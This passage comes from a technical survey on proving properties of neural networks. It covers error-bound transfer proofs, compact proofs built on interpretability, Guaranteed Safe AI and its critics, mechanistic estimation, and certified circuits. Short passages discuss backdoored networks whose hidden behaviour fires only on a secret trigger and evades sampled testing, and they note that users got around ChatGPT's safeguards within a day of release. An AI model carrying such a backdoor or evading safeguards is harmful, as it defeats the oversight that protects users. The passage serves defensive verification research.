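Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, turn this kind of argument into a formal rule. Their description is a smaller network, and the rule combines two certificates. One proves that the smaller network never gives a forbidden output, and the other proves that if the smaller network never does, the original never does either. They acknowledge that the rule is just an instance of "if A then B; A; therefore B". Its advantage is that different tools can supply the two certificates,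 and an independent program can check both. The proposal was work in progress and had no experiments yet.

How small δ has to be depends on the margin. Suppose a network chooses the symbol with the highest score, and the description gives the winner 3.0 and the runner-up 2.4. If δ is 0.25, the network's score for the winner is at least 2.75 and its score for the runner-up is at most 2.65, so the choice is the same. If δ is 0.35, the scores could be 2.65 and 2.75, which would reverse the choice. The decision is safe if the description's margin exceeds 2δ, because one score can fall by δ while the other rises by δ. The bracket network compares a single score with zero, so a distance of δ from zero is enough there.

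The first premise is easy to prove for a six-state machine. It is harder for the four-line bracket program, because the second line contains an MLP and the proof must account for its weights. Replacing that MLP with the counting rule makes the first premise easy again, but then the second premise has to account for any difference between the rule and the MLP. A verbal description can't be used until someone turns it into a rule that classifies every input.

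Computer-generated proofs also depend on the software that produces them, and verification tools sometimes contain bugs. A tool can guard against this by writing out its proof for a simpler program to check, but such proofs can be enormous. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports a method that shortens them by 37 to 82 percent on average. Another problem is rounding. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that a proof about exact real numbers is irrelevant to a network that computes with rounded ones. The objection is sound, but the proof can still apply to the network if δ includes the largest possible rounding error.

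### Why testing cannot supply the error bound

The second premise is about every input, whereas most of the evidence for circuits, programs and causal models is an average over a sample.

Testing a sample of inputs guarantees little. Suppose a network and its description agree on 3,000 random tests. If they actually disagreed at rate p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3000, which is 5 percent when p is about 0.001. At 95 percent confidence, the rate could therefore still be as high as 0.1 percent, or a million disagreements in a billion uses. Lowering that bound to one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a disagreement.

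Even that bound applies only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the tests, and they won't if somebody is looking for failures. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, even though it had been evaluated for months. In the extreme case, someone could plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only on a secret trigger, and finding it without the trigger could be as hard as breaking a code.

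A proof of the second premise would cover every input, including the trigger. If the network misbehaves on one string in a trillion and the description does not, their scores must differ on that string. A sound attempt to prove a small δ would then fail, whereas a test on sampled strings could miss the difference. But the failure alone would not show whether the network had a backdoor or the proof method was too weak.

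### Descriptions that allow too much, and descriptions that allow too little

A description can support a proof even if it matches the network poorly, as long as it errs only by allowing too much or only by allowing too little. A sound over-approximation allows everything the network can do, and perhaps more, so if it never allows a fifth bracket, neither does the network. An *under-approximation*, such as a list of the network's answers on 1,000 strings, allows only what the network really does, so it can prove that a behavior is present but not that it is absent.

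| Description | If it never allows a fifth bracket | If it sometimes does |
|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation | The network never does | Nothing follows until someone tries the string on the network |
| Under-approximation | Nothing follows | The network does too |
| Close match on a sample | Failures are probably rare on similar inputs | The network may do so too |

Most circuits and recovered programs belong in the last row. They can err in either direction, so we can't use them to rule anything out without a proven δ.

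In formal methods, a *simulation relation* pairs the states of a detailed system that runs step by step with the states of its description. The starting states must be paired, and bad states may pair only with bad ones. Whenever the system can move to a new state, the description must be able to move to a state paired with it. Every run of the system then has a counterpart in the description, so if the description never reaches a bad state, neither does the system.

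For the bracket generator, each string pairs with its depth in the D4 machine. The relation holds if, after every valid beginning, the network allows only symbols that the machine allows, though the network may forbid some of these. The relation also guarantees that the generator never leaves its domain through its own output, because adding an allowed symbol to a valid beginning always gives another valid beginning. A user can still take it outside that domain by typing in ba.

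Simulation and causal abstraction test different things. A simulation relation doesn't require the description and the network to get from input to output by the same method, but it must hold at every step that can occur.

### Shrinking a network without losing the guarantee

Researchers who verify networks have built over-approximations in practice, usually in the form of smaller networks. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, consider a network N with one output and try to prove that this output never exceeds a limit c:

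1. They split each neuron into at most four copies. All of a copy's outgoing weights have the same sign, and raising its activation can only push the final output one way. The split network computes exactly the same function.
2. They merge copies of the same type. If the outgoing weights are positive and a higher activation raises the output, the merged neuron takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights and the sum of the outgoing ones. Merging can therefore only raise the output, so the smaller network N̄ satisfies N(x) ≤ N̄(x) for every x.
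3. A verifier checks N̄. If its output never exceeds c, neither does N's.
4. If the verifier finds an input on which N̄ exceeds c, they try it on N. Either N also exceeds c, which refutes the property, or the alarm is false. After a false alarm they split some merged neurons again and return to step 3.

*Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) gives an example in which the original network outputs −6 on one input, the merged network outputs 6, and a partly restored version outputs 1. If the limit were 2, only the merged network would exceed it on this input, producing a false alarm.

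Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz tested their method on 45 drone collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 hidden neurons. With a limit of 20 hours per query, it solved 58 of 90 queries, while the same verifier solved 35 on the original networks. On queries that both solved, the median time fell from 63,671 to 1,045 seconds. But on 900 queries about small changes to the input, the method solved 805, compared with 893 without merging, although it was usually much faster when it succeeded. An over-approximation can lose so much detail that repairing it takes longer than checking the original network.

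Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, merge neurons that have nearly the same value throughout a given set of inputs. They replace each group with a constant and add an interval to the next layer to cover the error. In several networks that read handwritten digits, only 5 to 15 percent of the neurons remained, and the smaller networks were still accurate enough to verify every test image. An earlier method had to keep 80 to 90 percent of the neurons when it needed to provide guarantees.

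The tolerance for merging neurons affects how much can still be proved. In one network, a loose tolerance left 24 percent of the neurons, but only 69 percent of the images that could be verified with the original network could still be verified. A stricter tolerance left 42 percent of the neurons, and all of those images could still be verified. Each reduced network is valid only for one image and small changes to it, so a different image needs a new one. Proofs take less computation with these networks, but a merged neuron has no particular meaning, and the reduced networks don't show how the original recognizes digits.

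### How far a proof about the brackets could reach

From the recovered counting rule, we can calculate how accurate a description of the bracket network has to be. These calculations are worked examples, not published results. At length n, one bracket changes the shares by only 1/(n + 1), which is about 0.0066 at length 150 and 0.00067 at length 1,500.

Let the description's score for a be

(3.5 − d) / (n + 1),

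where d is the depth. The score is positive at depth three and negative at depth four, with equal room on both sides. At depth four it lies 0.5/(n + 1) below zero, so the proof needs a δ no larger than that: 0.0033 at length 150 and 0.00033 at length 1,500. If δ is 0.001 at every length, the proof works up to length 498 and fails from length 500 onward.

Multiplying the scores by 1,000 also multiplies any error in the shares by 1,000, so it helps only against errors that arise later in the computation. A more cautious rule, with a score of (4 − d)/(n + 1) − 0.001, would make the proof work at every length, because the description's score at depth four would always be −0.001. But from length 999 onward this rule also forbids *a* at depth three, and from length 4,000 onward it forbids *a* even when no bracket is open, so the network would be safe on long strings because it forbade *a* where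 it should allow it.

The actual bracket network takes strings only up to a fixed length, so a proof does not have to cover arbitrarily long ones, but there are still far too many to check one by one. The recovered method suggests a way to group them. If the head gave every position exactly the same weight, and each symbol contributed the same vector at every position, the network's answer would depend only on the string's length, depth and last symbol. At depth four, the last symbol is always *a*, because a final *b* would mean that five brackets had been open. This leaves 74 cases, one for each even length from 4 to 150.

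A trained head meets these conditions only approximately, so a proof would still have to bound the deviation for all the strings. But this example shows how an explanation can make a proof shorter. Researchers have tried this idea on a network that picks the largest of several numbers.

### Requirements that nobody can state exactly

A proof must start from an exact definition of the property, which we have for the bracket property but not for "the network does not deceive its users." Whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the speaker believes and what the listener will conclude, and the network's output scores include neither.

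Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty when they discuss harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on countless facts about the world. A rule could instead require that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would need a reliable way to read its beliefs, and "harm" has disputed borderline cases either way. They note similar problems with a rule that a system must never lie. A measurable stand-in for harm may work in ordinary situations and fail when a capable system optimizes against it.

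One reply is to prove something narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials. Another is to state the requirement for the whole system. A collision is much easier to define than correct recognition of a pedestrian in every image, which nobody can define exactly. A third is to choose a condition stricter than necessary, such as keeping a machine within a region of states that engineers know to be safe.

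These replies work for machines with a limited task. They help little with deception in open conversation, where nobody knows of a strict condition that would guarantee honesty and still let the system say anything useful. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, concedes that the approach is not promising for safe chatbots because natural language is too open a domain.

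### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Even an exact requirement may concern events outside the network. A proof about output scores can show that a controller never sends a certain command, but not that a drone never hits anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose that safety-critical AI should come with a guarantee built from three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
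- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier may check each output before it takes effect. The guarantee then depends on the world model, which is the part the critics mainly criticize.

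Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the verification covered only the program's internal correctness. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk of failure on Mars missions, and the proof did not address the rest.

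Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. Predicting exactly what a new virus will do would require simulating a human body of about 36 trillion cells for years, starting from detailed measurements of its condition. A leading simulation from 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that the proposal only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, adds that errors in observation, memory, planning or control can lead to unsafe decisions even when predictions are accurate.

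The main reply is that a world model can be an over-approximation too. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* compares this to a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true without being exact. For viruses, it proposes checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell. If none could, the virus is harmless, and there is no need to simulate a human body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, because over-approximations usually rule out some safe cases. Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI would also monitor the system in use and switch to a simpler backup controller if events departed from the model.

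Dalrymple and colleagues add that a guarantee can account for the chance that the world model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This lower bound can fall quickly as n grows. With an ε of 0.001, it is about 37 percent after 1,000 steps.

These replies answer the charge that a world model must be exact, but Hatfield-Dodds's objection remains. In the transfer argument, a proof can in principle establish δ because the network is a mathematical object with known weights, which the real world is not. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites work on learning world models with measurable error, but any measurement of the real world is a sample and has the limits of one. The guarantee is therefore most convincing in environments that people have built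 and whose rules they know, such as software and computer chips.

The best-known attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a program that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, began under Dalrymple. The program has since moved in this direction. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the program would stop investing in specialized AI systems and expand its mathematical tools instead, because general AI models had improved faster than expected. The program's web page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications.

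We can also avoid relying on the second premise by using the description in place of the network. Someone who needs only a bracket checker could install the six-state machine, and the proof would then apply to it directly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists a general version of this idea, in which researchers extract part of what a network has learned and turn it into verified code. However, much of what networks do well may have no short description, which would limit this approach. For example, a physicist can usually write a program to steer a rocket, but not one to recognize a familiar person.

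## Proofs built on an explanation: the network that picks the largest of four numbers

The counting method could shorten a proof about the bracket network by sorting its inputs into a few cases. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested on trained transformers whether an explanation makes possible a proof that takes much less computation than running the network on every input.

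### The network and its method

The task is to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points. Each had one layer with a single attention head, a residual stream of width 32, and no MLP. Training used less than 2.5 percent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The networks' average accuracy over all possible inputs was 0.9992.

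In such a small network, the output scores are the sum of a direct contribution from the last number and a contribution from the head. Two tables describe most of what the head does. One gives the attention score for each pair of numbers, and the other gives the effect on the output scores of attending to each number.

The attention score rises by an average of 1.236 for each step up in the number attended to. The softmax turns differences between scores into ratios, so each step multiplies the attention by e^1.236, or about 3.4. On the input 20, 50, 48, 10, the 50 gets about 12 times as much attention as the 48, and about 92 percent of the total. The head then copies the number it attends to by raising that number's output score more than any other. Copying fails for numbers below about 7, but only around 0.01 percent of inputs consist entirely of such small numbers. The order of the numbers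 hardly matters.

### From 2⁴⁷ operations to 2²¹

Each theorem states that a network's average accuracy is at least b. Its proof consists of a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design, and a record of that calculation on one network's weights. The number of arithmetic operations in the calculation is used as the length of the proof.

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. It gives the exact accuracy and takes about 2⁴⁷ operations.

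The *cubic* proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. The network must be right on the input 10, 30, 50, 20 if it is right on every simpler input made from the same numbers with the same largest and last number, such as 10, 10, 50, 20 and 30, 30, 50, 20. This is because the head outputs a weighted average, so a mixture of 10 and 30 can't be worse than the worse of the two. The proof also assumes the least favorable order. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.953.

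The *sub-cubic* proofs don't go through the third number one value at a time. They rely on the finding that much smaller numbers get little attention. If all the other numbers are below the largest by at least a chosen gap, the proofs assume that they shift the output scores in the most harmful direction available. If one of them is closer than that, the proofs count the input as wrong. The best of these proofs takes about 2²¹ operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.702.

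| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, terms bounded separately | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Attention table simplified | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
| Attention table never multiplied out | 2²¹ | 0.316 | 2¹² |
| Direct path simplified, crude error bound | 2²¹ | 0.000003 | 2¹³ |

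The fourth row shows how much the guarantee depends on how the worst cases are calculated. Suppose one term of a score is y and another is −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. Their sum is always 0. Taking the worst case of each term separately gives 0 for the first and −10 for the second, but y can't be 0 and 10 at once. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this underestimation by moving the average effect of the shared quantity from one term into the other before taking worst cases. The guarantee is half as large without this step.

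The methods in the last three rows need computation that grows more slowly as the network gets larger. In a network this small, they save almost no computation, and their guarantees are weaker. The last method certifies only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

The reduction in computation is much larger for longer inputs. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4 percent.

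It is less clear how much of the reduction in computation comes from understanding the network. Most of the reduction comes with the cubic proof, which uses little more than the fact that attention computes an average and the observation that input order hardly matters. Only the sub-cubic proofs use the finding that the network attends more to larger numbers. They reduce computation by a further factor of 16 but lose a quarter of the guaranteed accuracy. Gross and colleagues say that the proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights.

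### Pessimal ablation and unexplained dimensions

Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a *pessimal ablation*, a form of patching that sets the unexplained parts of the network to whatever values would hurt its performance most. If an explanation holds up under this test, its success can't be due to a lucky choice of patch.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" measures how much a proof leaves uninterpreted by counting its *unexplained dimensions*, the values that someone would still have to look up one by one after accepting everything the proof assumes about the network's structure. The brute-force proof assumes nothing, so it treats the network as a table with 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ entries. The cubic proof splits the network into its paths and needs only a few much smaller tables, with about 2¹⁴ entries in total. Proofs with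 fewer unexplained dimensions were generally shorter.

The shorter proofs also generally gave weaker bounds. A shorter description usually loses something, so comparing proofs of the same kind is a fairer test of the method. The simplified attention table has a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. In the real tables, this pattern was on average about 620 times as strong as the next. Among the 151 networks, those in which it dominated more tended to get tighter bounds from the same proof. The correlation was moderate, but it suggests that a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound.

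Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations because such proofs account for many explanatory virtues at once. A vague explanation leaves too much of the network's behavior to be bounded by the worst case, and an overly detailed one makes the proof long.

### Small errors in the worst combination

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless error. The attention table is the product of four matrices. After the researchers removed the strongest patterns from each matrix, the remainders looked like random noise. A proof has to bound how much this noise can change the difference between two attention scores. Multiplying the remainders together gives the answer directly, but it takes a lot of computation, which the shortest proofs are meant to avoid. The alternative is to measure each remainder separately and assume that they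 combine in the worst way.

The table below shows the results for one network. Changing a number by one step changes the attention score by about 7 on this scale, so the last column gives each error in steps.

| Method | Largest possible error | In steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the remainders | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply their largest stretching factors | 43 | 6 |
| Bound them one after another, row by row | 97 | 14 |
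| Multiply their overall sizes (Frobenius norms) | 2,732 | 390 |

The true error is too small to make the network confuse neighboring numbers. With an error bound of 14 steps, however, the proof cannot rule out that the network confuses 50 with 37, so it cannot cover any input where another number is that close to the largest. This alone excludes about 60 percent of inputs, which is consistent with the guarantee of 0.316 for this kind of proof. A bound of 390 steps is useless, since the numbers differ by at most 63.

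The same thing happens from layer to layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the rule: if the description is off by at most ε before a layer, the layer can stretch differences by at most a factor K, and the description of the layer itself adds an error of at most η, then

new ε = K × ε + η.

If η is 0.01 and K is 2, the bound after L layers is 0.01 × (2^L − 1). This is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two, 0.07 after three, 0.63 after six and about 41 after twelve. If the last layer produces the output scores and the winner leads by 1, the proof fails at six layers, because 0.63 is more than half the lead. With K equal to 1, the bound after twelve layers would be 0.12. If the errors were also independent, they would partly cancel, and the typical total would be about 0.035.

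Real errors seldom all point in the direction that the next layer stretches most. But a proof must show why they never do, and Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short reason. That would seriously limit the approach, because better interpretability would not remove the problem.

### Group operations, modular addition and a language model

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of two inconsistent explanations for the same network comes from networks that combine permutations. A permutation reorders a list, and applying two in a row gives another permutation. The network receives two permutations of five objects and has to output the result. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that the network represents permutations as matrices and multiplies them. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) proposed instead that each neuron sorts permutations into classes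 and responds the same way to every member of a class.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found further structure that accounts for both observations, then tried to turn explanations into proofs. They build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly, then count the inputs on which its margin is larger than the greatest possible difference between it and the trained network. This is the transfer argument from the last section. The idealized network's symmetry makes its margin the same on every input, so one run is enough to find it.

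They trained 100 networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of them. For about half it guaranteed nothing. On inspection, many of those departed from the explanation, for example by lacking some of the neurons it requires. A proof based on the class explanation guaranteed 0 percent in every case. Causal interventions had been less informative, since they gave similar results even on a network that could not have been using that method.

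A proof's failure is weaker evidence about an explanation than its success, because someone has to translate the informal explanation into a calculation, and a poor translation can make the proof fail even when the explanation is good. The class explanation did describe real properties of the neurons, but it left too much unspecified to support a bound.

Neither of the first two tasks tests a proof on a transformer's MLP. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied one in a transformer that adds two numbers a and b and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier work had described what goes into this MLP and what comes out, but not how it gets from one to the other. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, so that the neurons together approximate an integral:

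∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs over a full circle, k is a frequency and c is a possible answer. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. They could bound the error of the approximation in time proportional to the number of weights, without trying all pairs of inputs. This limits how far the MLP departs from the integral, which is less than a guarantee about the final answers.

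People wrote all these proofs by hand, one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to derive such a proof automatically from a *crosscoder*, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that uses a single list of features to rebuild the activations at many layers. In a small language model that writes children's stories, the resulting bounds were informative for single MLP layers but not for the whole model. One large source of error is that several features act on the same neuron, whose nonlinear function prevents the proof from treating them separately. Training the crosscoder with a penalty raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 80 percent and increased reconstruction error by only about 20 percent. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that proof methods of this kind are still confined to small models.

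### From average accuracy to "never"

A guarantee of at least 0.953 average accuracy allows about 787,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, so such a bound cannot establish a safety property. Several things would have to change before this kind of proof could establish one.

The theorem would have to cover every input. The existing calculations partly meet this requirement, because they check each group of inputs separately before computing the average. Gross and colleagues point out that this lets them bound accuracy for any distribution of inputs. But if an attacker chooses the input, the guaranteed accuracy is zero unless every group passes the check.

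The network would also have to satisfy the property. A typical network here has an accuracy of 0.9992, which means around 13,000 errors, so nobody can prove that it is always right. A weaker requirement, such as never answering with a number more than ten below the largest, might hold and would need a smaller margin. The bracket property is weaker than full accuracy in the same way.

Any inputs that the compact proof doesn't certify would need a separate check. For four numbers, running the network on the 787,000 uncertified inputs would take about 5 percent as much work as brute force. For 20 numbers, about 10³⁵ inputs would remain, which is too many to run, so the compact proof would have to certify every input. The proofs also treat the weights as exact real numbers, and Gross and colleagues left the effect of rounding to later work.

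Other work still proves worst-case guarantees, but over a smaller set of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about attention that hold for every small change to one given input.

### Estimating instead of proving

Gross and colleagues suggest another way to avoid compounding errors, by replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic estimates of typical behavior. The Alignment Research Center, a research group that funded their project, works mainly on this approach. It assumes that quantities are independent unless there is a known reason why they are not. Unexplained errors should then partly cancel, as noise usually does.

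The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains the attraction with an example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions are all true, each has a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Finding one by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ samples, whereas estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million.

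The group calls such estimates *mechanistic* because they are derived from the network's structure instead of from a sample of its outputs. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that every network has an explanation, no longer than the network itself, that lets a mechanistic method estimate average outputs at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. An algorithm must be able to use the explanation, but people need not be able to understand it.

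The most recent result is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts with a bell-shaped distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running any input through the network. It tracks the means of the activations, how the activations vary together, and further measures of how their distribution departs from a bell curve. For networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best methods had about a thousandth of the squared error of sampling with the same amount of computation. With four layers, their squared error was 10 to 100 times smaller than that of sampling, and with eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

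The method did especially well on rare events. Using as much computation as running the network on 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30 percent. That many samples would nearly always include no such event. The estimates can also guide training, so a developer could in principle train a network to avoid a disaster that never occurred during training.

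An estimate of this kind is not a guarantee. If the three conditions in the example always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. A backdoor would be an overlooked connection of this sort. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues expect that handling adversarially chosen networks will require access to the process that selected their weights.

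Estimation is also harder for trained networks than for random ones, because the estimate has to account for the structure that training creates. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the new result to part of the base case of a proof by induction, and trained networks to the much harder inductive step. According to Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, even matching random sampling on one trained network with 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough.

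## Checking circuits with solvers, and building networks that can be checked

People wrote the proofs in the last section by hand, but some programs can search for proofs about networks. A *neural-network verifier* takes a network, a condition on its inputs, and a condition that defines an unsafe output. It then looks for an input that meets the input condition and produces an unsafe output. For the bracket network, the input condition would be that the string is the beginning of a D4 string and has four brackets open, and the unsafe output would be a positive score for *a*.

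The search can end in three ways. The verifier may find such an input, which is a counterexample. It may prove that there is none, so the network has the property throughout the region. Or it may run out of time and report "unknown".

Verifiers work best on networks that use ReLU. A ReLU neuron has two cases, positive input and negative input, and is linear in each. If the verifier fixes the case for every neuron, the network becomes linear and easy to check. But 20 neurons that could each be in either case produce about a million combinations. Verifiers therefore start with rough bounds, like those Ladner and Althoff computed for autoencoders, and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose. The general problem is NP-hard, so some queries take too long for any known method.

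An annual competition compares the tools on standard hardware, with standard file formats for networks and properties. The sixth round had eight teams and 25 sets of benchmark problems, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) cover the latest round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

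### Checking a circuit against its network

A verifier checks one network at a time, whereas faithfulness is a relation between two, the full network and the circuit. Hadad and colleagues join the two into a single network, which they call a *siamese encoding*:

1. They make a copy of the network in which every activation outside the circuit has a fixed patch value.
2. They feed the same input to the original and the copy.
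3. They define an output as unsafe if the two scores for the correct class differ by more than a tolerance δ.

If the verifier proves that a region contains no unsafe inputs, the circuit stays within δ of the network on that score for all of the region's infinitely many inputs.

A second version of the encoding tests the patches. The circuit runs on a fixed input x while the full network runs on another input z, and the activations outside the circuit take their values from z. The verifier must check every z in a region. Many zero-patched and mean-patched circuits failed this test in the results reported earlier.

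In the main experiment on inputs, Hadad and colleagues used two searches to prune small image networks. Both tried removing one part at a time and replaced the outputs of removed parts with zeros. A part was a neuron in the digit network and a filter, a small pattern detector applied across the whole image, in the others. The sampling search removed a part if the circuit stayed within the tolerance on a batch of three images. The certified search removed a part only if the verifier proved that the circuit stayed within the tolerance for those images and every slightly altered version of them.

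| Images | Parts in the network | Sampled circuit: average size | Sampled circuits that passed the verifier | Certified circuit: average size | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
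| Runways (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All certified circuits pass by design. They were only slightly larger than the sampled ones, so most sampled circuits seem to have been missing only a few parts. Sampling took less than half a second per circuit.

The regions were small, and enlarging them made the circuits much less informative. For handwritten digits, the table allows each input value to change by up to 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised this limit to 0.05, none of the sampled circuits passed, and the certified circuits kept an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons. In the experiment on patches, both certified and uncertified circuits in the photograph network kept an average of 64 to 66 of the 72 filters. Finding a certified circuit took about 90 minutes.

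For digits and photographs, the main test allowed a difference of up to 2 points in the score for the correct class and put no limit on the other scores, so a certified circuit could choose a different class from the network. Hadad and colleagues also defined a version of the test that requires the circuit and the network to choose the same class.

In principle, such a certificate can supply the error bound the transfer argument needs, provided it covers every score the safety property involves. But the siamese encoding contains the full network as well as the circuit, so the verifier has to handle both. Anyone who can run that query could also try to verify the safety property directly on the network. A certified circuit is therefore more useful as a reliable explanation than as a way to simplify a safety proof.

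*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the discovered circuit stays stable when the set of example images changes. Many circuits are hard to trust because they depend on the examples used to find them. This guarantee addresses that problem, but a stable circuit can still disagree with the network on some inputs.

### Near-exact circuits in a language model

Transformers are harder for solvers than these image networks because attention multiplies activations by each other, and softmax and layer normalization are not piecewise linear either. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, changed a transformer to avoid most of these operations and tried to prove exact statements about its circuits.

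Somani studied two tasks. In one, the model chooses a single or double quotation mark to close a string. In the other, it chooses a square or curly closing bracket to match the opening one, which is a simpler task than tracking depth in D4. Only the two candidate symbols count, so the circuit's decision is whichever of the two gets the higher score. Somani checks four properties over a stated domain of prompts, D:

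| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | For every prompt in D, the circuit makes the same decision as a short reference program |
| Invariance | Any two prompts in D that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task get the same decision |
| Edge necessity | For every edge in the circuit, there is a prompt in D on which setting that edge to zero changes the decision |
| Robustness | For every prompt in D, changing each coordinate of the final stream vector by up to ε leaves the decision the same |

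The first three properties concern a finite list of prompts, so a computer could check them by running the circuit on each prompt. Robustness covers infinitely many changes, so checking it requires a proof.

All four properties held for both tasks in a model with about 8,000 parameters and 128 possible inputs per task. However, when Somani retrained the model with the same design, the robustness check returned "unknown" for half of the inputs, though it found no wrong decisions. The model used a piecewise-linear substitute for layer normalization, and the proof failed whenever a small change could cross from one linear piece to another. A version without normalization passed at every tested ε.

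Somani then moved to a model the size of GPT-2 small, which used *sparsemax* instead of softmax and a variant of ReLU in its MLPs. Sparsemax gives many positions an attention weight of exactly zero. Further training made it possible to remove all 25 normalization steps. Together, these changes raised the model's prediction loss from 3.134 to 3.206.

Somani first tried to find circuits in this model by pruning. In each of three rounds, the search used all the prompts from earlier rounds, and the final test used prompts that nobody had looked at.

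| Round | Prompts used in the search | Fresh prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| Second | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| Third | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

These scores are excellent by the usual standards of circuit research, but a single wrong answer refutes the claim that a circuit is always right. The only perfect bracket circuit contained all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it was hardly simpler than the model itself.

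Both tasks require the model to detect an opening symbol and copy its type, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the difference between them. Somani attributes the difference to how the model distributes the two behaviors among its parts; even a short algorithm can be spread across a whole network.

### Building the quote circuit

After these failures, Somani stopped looking for an exact circuit and built one instead. The domain was the 1,280 prompts from the third round, half for each type of quotation mark. Somani used no fresh prompts this time, because the aim was to prove something about these 1,280.

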